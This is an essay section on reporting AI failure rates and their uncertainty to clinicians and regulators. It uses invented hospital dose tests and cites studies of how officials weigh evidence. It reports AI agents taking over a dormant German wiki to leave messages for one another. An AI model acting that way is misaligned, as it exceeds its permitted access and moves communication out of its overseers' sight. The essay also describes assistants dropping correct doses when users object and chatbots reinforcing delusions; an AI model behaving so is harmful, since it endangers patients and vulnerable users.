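A tool can also show the uncertainty of its prediction for each patient, but clinicians do not always use this information well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's probabilities for each disease. On average, the probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate. They improved accuracy when they were close to 0% or 100%, and reduced it when they were in between. The radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and took longer when they saw them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to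 give a case to the AI or to the radiologist than to both.

The form of an AI model's output also affects how much it helps clinicians. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) asked clinicians to choose between seven possible diagnoses for images of skin lesions. When an AI model gave a probability for each diagnosis, the share of correct answers rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. A single probability that the lesion was malignant didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it didn't help clinicians choose between the seven. But a deliberately faulty AI misled experts as well as beginners.

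Explanations do little to protect clinicians from a faulty model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly better than with the biased model alone.

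None of these experiments compared the same AI output with and without a statement of its uncertainty, and all three used image models rather than chatbots. But they show that clinical training doesn't protect people from a wrong answer that looks authoritative. A report on the assistant should therefore name a check that doesn't depend on the pharmacist noticing when an answer seems uncertain.

### The dose test for a hospital pharmacist

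The company's figure of 16 in 1,000 comes from a script in which a member of the public objects once. Hospital staff object differently. A doctor might cite a patient's blood results, which the assistant could find more persuasive. So the hospital should run its own test, and its report could read (all details invented):

> Between 23 and 27 November 2026, we asked version 1 of the assistant about 600 prescriptions. It gave the correct dose each time. We then questioned the dose as a doctor or nurse might, and the assistant withdrew it in 18 of the 600 conversations, or 30 in 1,000 (19 to 47, allowing for chance). This happened more often for patients with kidney disease (10 of 150) than for other patients (8 of 450). In 4 of the 18 cases, the new dose could have caused serious harm. We did not test doses for children or pregnant women, so please don't use the assistant for these patients.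 If it changes any other dose after you question it, look the dose up in the hospital's medicines guide before you dispense.

If staff question 200 correct doses a month, and their patients resemble those in the test, the pharmacy should expect about six withdrawals a month. A safety committee can use that number to decide whether looking up each changed dose is enough or whether the hospital should switch to another version.

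The severity figure, four cases in 600, is about 7 in 1,000, but the interval runs from 3 to 17 in 1,000. The pharmacist would do the same check at either end of that range, so the short report can leave the interval out, though the committee's version can include it.

One common mistake in reports to clinicians is to give a single failure rate for all patients. This report gives separate rates, which are 67 in 1,000 for patients with kidney disease (37 to 118) and 18 in 1,000 for the others (9 to 35). The overall rate of 30 in 1,000 depends on how many prescriptions the hospital tested from each group. If half had been for kidney patients, it would have been 42, with no change in the assistant's behaviour. A pharmacist on a kidney ward who saw only the overall rate would expect fewer than half of the failures she was likely to meet.

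Another fault is to state accuracy without a base rate. Suppose a vendor sells an alert for wrong doses as "97% accurate", meaning its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. If 20 of every 10,000 prescriptions contain a wrong dose, only 6% of the alerts are right. Many of the doctors in the Istanbul survey would probably have guessed close to 97%.

A caveat that doesn't say what to do, such as "performance may vary, so use clinical judgement", moves the responsibility to the clinician without telling her anything she can use. "We did not test doses for children, so please don't use the assistant for them" is a little longer, but she can follow it.

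### What a psychiatrist can infer about one patient

A psychiatrist might be treating a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him and who talks to a chatbot for several hours a day. *Who's in Charge?* reports that chatbots actually distorted users' view of reality in 0.048% of conversations. If she has read that figure, she might conclude that the chatbot almost certainly didn't distort her patient's view of reality.

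That would be a mistake, even though the rate is sound. The rate is a share of conversations, and he may have had thousands. He also isn't a typical user, because he has come to see a psychiatrist. Suppose a chatbot has reinforced a delusion in 50 of 100,000 users, and that 10 of those 50 and 990 of the others see a psychiatrist. The share among users who see a psychiatrist is then 10 in 1,000, or 20 times the rate among all users. It would probably be higher still among patients who have delusions and use chatbots heavily. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones, so she can't work out a probability for this man.

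OpenAI's mental health figures are no better for this purpose, because they count signs of illness in users' messages and don't measure how the chatbot replied.

A clinician can learn from the published rate that the behaviour occurs, so it is worth asking her patient about. She would learn far more from his conversations with the chatbot, if he is willing to share them. She could see whether it agreed with him about the neighbours and whether it advised him to stop his medicine. But even a transcript full of agreement wouldn't show that the chatbot caused his illness. He may have held the belief for months before he mentioned it, and people who are becoming unwell may turn to chatbots because they sleep badly or have stopped seeing friends. The dates can help, since a belief he described to his family in March can't have started in a conversation in June.

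A report for psychiatrists could put this in a few sentences:

> In about 5 of every 10,000 conversations we studied, the chatbot appears to have distorted what the user believed. You can't tell from this rate whether it happened to your patient or caused any symptoms, and the low rate isn't a reason to rule it out. If a patient has new or worsening delusions, we suggest asking whether they discuss them with a chatbot and how it replies. If they agree, we also suggest reading some of the conversations together and checking whether these have led them to change any medicine.

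## Reporting to regulators

Regulators need the rate across all conversations, though it reveals little about one patient, because they decide for everyone who uses the assistant. They often have to compare the rate with a legal limit, so a small difference can determine whether a product stays on sale. They can also demand the data behind it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information about general-purpose AI models, gain access to them and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A report to a regulator can therefore be long and technical, though officials also misread evidence.

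### How officials respond to new evidence

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) questioned 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of two development banks. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment. They then saw two hypothetical study results and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the person expected, and whether they came with narrow intervals, wide intervals or none.

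The researchers calculated the weight, k, that each person gave to the new results:

k = (new estimate − old estimate) / (study result − old estimate)

Someone who ignores the study has a k of 0, and someone who adopts its result has a k of 1. The ideal value depends on how unsure the person was and how precise the study is:

k = (standard deviation of old belief)² / ((standard deviation of old belief)² + (standard error of study)²)

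Suppose an official expects 30 withdrawn doses in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 5, and a test finds 16. If the test used 4,000 conversations, its standard error is about 2 in 1,000, so k, the weight given to the test result, should be 25/29, or 0.86, and the official's estimate should fall to about 18. If it used only 400, the standard error is about 6, k should be 0.41, and the estimate should fall to about 24.

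Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad. When only extreme answers were excluded, k was 0.17 higher for good news, but in a stricter analysis the difference was smaller and not significant. Participants also adjusted too little for the width of the interval, though the evidence for this is weaker because the effect was significant in only one of three main analyses. In a simulation with both biases, a typical participant who had seen six studies would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased person would expect 4.1. The participant's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, so overconfidence was the bigger problem. The researchers' biases were not significantly smaller than the policymakers'.

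People did respond to intervals when they divided real money between programmes. Wide intervals reduced the share they gave to cash payments by 8.4 percentage points, while an effect one point larger raised it by 7.1 points.

A regulator biased towards good news would be too easily reassured when a test finds fewer AI failures than expected. People whose job is to find problems might have the opposite bias, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

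### Which presentations helped

Vivalt and Coville found that people changed their estimates more when they saw the range containing the middle half of the results as well as the interval. That question was about temperatures, though, and changing an estimate more doesn't always make it more accurate.

Giving the sample size seems more useful. In a follow-up with online workers, not officials, participants bid tokens for the results of studies that differed in precision. These are the average bids:

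| How participants learned the precision | Most precise study | Least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| Ideal bid | 39.8 | 4.9 |

Participants were better at telling good studies from poor ones when they saw sample sizes, but they still distinguished between them far too little. They also bid more for a 99% interval than for the 95% interval from the same study, which suggests that many didn't understand what the percentage meant. A report should therefore always give "62 of 4,000" beside the interval.

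Officials also respond too weakly to the size of an effect. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US federal employees the most they would pay for hypothetical programmes. The sample was 192 employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. When a programme's impact doubled, the amount they would pay rose by only about 26%. It rose by about 50% when they saw two programmes side by side, and by about 44% when they saw the yearly cost per person helped. Some of the weak response may reflect real preferences, but presentation changed it, which suggests that the difficulty of the calculation also mattered.

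For the dose test, this supports showing both versions' results together and converting the rates into yearly totals. If users object to a million correct doses a year and the test rates apply, version 1 would withdraw about 15,500 of them and version 2 about 7,750.

The newest study suggests that officials look at the size of an effect and largely overlook how researchers measured it. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 US local officials pairs of invented programme evaluations and asked which programme, if any, they would recommend.

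| Change in the evaluation | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 points (not significant) |

Officials also thought that evaluations that found large effects had better methods, even when the methods were the same. They were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change than when they saw it as a difference in percentage points.

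Fewer than 1% of the officials contacted took part, so the sample may be unusual. Officials in other studies have cared more about sample size. In *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), Brazilian mayors gave more weight to larger studies. US education officials did the same in Nakajima (2021), although they didn't prefer experiments to observational studies. Spohn and colleagues described each programme with 15 facts, so the officials may have overlooked the sample size.

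None of these studies set out to recruit AI regulators, so probably few or none took part. The tasks also differed from regulators' work, because participants chose programmes to fund and didn't have to decide whether a product had broken a legal limit.

### What the reporting laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most advanced ones. Their providers must report "relevant information" about serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay (quoted in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*). Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for a model report before release and an incident report when something goes seriously wrong.

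The first incident report is due within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Updates are due every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises.

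The US has no general disclosure duty, but California and New York have laws for the largest developers. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It will also require confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. California can fine companies up to $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella.

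| Duty | Probability | Confidence statement | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, incidents | No | No | Relevant information and corrective measures |
| EU code, model report | Yes, but a word is enough | No set form, but companies must explain uncertainties and assumptions | All relevant test results and how the company obtained them |
| EU code, incident report | No | No, but companies must record what they don't yet know | Dates, harm, people affected, chain of events, causes and response |
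| California | None listed | None listed | How the company assesses risks, and critical safety incidents |
| New York, from 2027 | None listed | None listed | Safety framework, risk summaries and critical safety incidents |

The entries for the two states are based on the summaries by Pao and colleagues and by Merken and Scarcella. Neither summary mentions a required probability or confidence level.

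Only one duty in the table clearly requires a probability, and it lets the company write "unlikely". Readers differ widely on what that word means, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did on "serious possibility". None of the listed requirements includes an interval. The code mentions statistical significance only as one example of how a company could show that an evaluation is sound.

A finding like the dose test's result could easily fall outside all of these duties. It is a rate from a test, with no victim to report, and a company could argue that withdrawn doses aren't a systemic or catastrophic risk. But if the company learned that a user had died after following the assistant's advice, the code's ten-day deadline would apply.

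### OpenAI's report on the German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to leave messages for one another. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when, according to Fortune (2026). A Commission spokesperson said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

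Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have published the report, so outsiders can't judge how it describes the uncertainty. They also can't tell whether it met a deadline. The deadlines run from the day a company learns of its model's involvement. The code requires a report to include the dates of the incident but not the date of that discovery, and a good incident report should give both.

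It isn't clear which deadline applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a disused wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026).

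### An interval that ends just below the limit

Suppose a law allows an assistant to withdraw a correct dose in no more than 2% of conversations in which the user objects. Version 1's measured rate is 1.55%, and the upper end of its interval is 1.98%. The company would probably like to write that version 1 "complies".

The test counts in version 1's favour. If the true rate on this script were exactly 2%, only about 1 in 50 tests this size would produce 62 withdrawals or fewer. But the margin is tiny. With 63 withdrawals, the upper end of the interval would have been 2.01%. A regulator who wanted a 99% interval would get an upper end of 2.1% from the original 62.

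The bigger problem is that the law applies to real users. If they usually object twice, the rate could be 45 in 1,000, as in the earlier example, and the product would break the limit by a wide margin. "Complies" is a claim about the product in use, which the company hasn't tested. It could write instead:

> On our test script, version 1's rate was 1.55% (1.21% to 1.98%, allowing for chance), which is below the 2% limit. We have not measured the rate among real users, so we can't yet say whether version 1 meets the limit in use.

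The law should also say whether the company must show that its rate is below the limit or the regulator must show that it is above. Neither could do so with 10 withdrawals in 400 conversations, which give a range of 1.4% to 4.5%.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

A company may also report that its assistant never failed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^3,000. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

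p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) = 0.001, or 0.1%

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut that gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n after n tests without a failure. It works because the natural logarithm of 20 (1/0.05) is almost exactly 3. The limit is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the top of the two-sided Wilson interval, which is 0.13% here.

If users object to a million correct doses a year, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 withdrawn doses. The company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. An accurate report would be "no failures in 3,000 tests, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,000".

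### The order of the report

A regulator's report can begin with the finding and what it means for the limit, followed by the reasons for doubt. For version 1, with an invented disagreement, it could read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | Version 1 withdrew a correct dose in 62 of 4,000 test conversations (1.55%). Version 2 did so in 31 of 4,000 (0.78%). |
| Bearing on the limit | Version 1's rate on this test is below the 2% limit, but we can't yet say whether it meets the limit in use. |
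| Interval | 1.21% to 1.98%. One more case would have raised the upper end to 2.01%. |
| Quality of evidence | Strong for this script, because two pharmacists read every transcript. Weak for real users, because we wrote the conversations. |
| Dissenting views | One pharmacist would also have counted eight replies that cast doubt on the dose without dropping it. That would make 70 cases (1.75%), with an interval up to 2.2%. |
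| Further testing | If the rate among real users is also 1.55%, a random sample of about 7,000 real conversations in which a user objected to a correct dose would have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 2%. |
| Data | All 4,000 transcripts for each version, the script, the counting rules and both pharmacists' marks. |

The second row matters most for a reader who stops early, so it has to include the main qualification. The quality of evidence needs its own row because officials may otherwise infer it from the size of the result. The dissenting view includes a number so the regulator can see that the disagreement affects the legal question. Nobody appears to have tested this order of rows on regulators.

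### The developer's interest in the format

The developer usually runs the test, writes the report and profits if the product stays on sale. The developer can mislead a regulator using only accurate numbers. For example, "Withdrawals fell by 50%" is true of version 2, and officials seem to find percentage changes especially persuasive. New York will forbid materially false or misleading statements in reports to the regulator, but it may be hard to prove that an accurate percentage misled anyone.

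A company can also choose which tests to report. Suppose a version's true rate is exactly 2%, and the company runs the dose test on it 20 times. There is about a 35% chance that at least one run will find 62 cases or fewer. If the company reports only that run, the regulator will see an interval that ends below the limit. The EU code helps by requiring companies to report all relevant results, but the companies decide which results are relevant.

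The code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For version 1, five random transcripts would have only a 7.5% chance of including a withdrawn dose. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives these reports, would need about 190 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples, and should when failures are rare.

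Companies take a legal risk if their public statements don't match what they tell regulators. Pao and colleagues describe the case of Cruise, a driverless-car company whose vehicle hit a pedestrian in 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. When investors sued, the court compared this account with the regulatory record and allowed key claims to proceed. It also held Cruise to the technical definition of "Level 4 autonomy", but not to the vaguer "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public. This is good advice when plain language makes a statement clearer, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid terms that anyone could check.

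Fixed formats limit these choices. The Commission published a template for incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A template for test results could require counts, denominators, intervals and a list of every test run. But fixed fields suit the problems regulators expected, and the German wiki shows how quickly a new problem can appear. Companies may also work on the measured behaviour and neglect the rest. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, but that interval may be too long for AI.

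Outside evaluators can choose tests that the developer wouldn't. The code requires companies to give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But a version with few safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, outside testing can delay a release, and someone has to pay for the work. If the developer pays, the evaluators may hesitate to report findings that could lose them a customer.

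Evaluators' independence matters because officials trust experts. Vivalt, Coville and Kc found in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* that policymakers would accept a programme whose estimated effect on enrolment was 5 points smaller if a local expert recommended it. An evaluator's approval could similarly outweigh a worrying result, so the report should name whoever chose and paid the evaluator.

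For the dose test, a regulator could set the counting rules and the format, and have an outside laboratory write a new script that the company doesn't see in advance. The company could add its own analysis under a separate heading. The regulator would still need staff who can read the transcripts. The chairs thought the AI Office had too few and recommended that its safety unit grow to 100 people.
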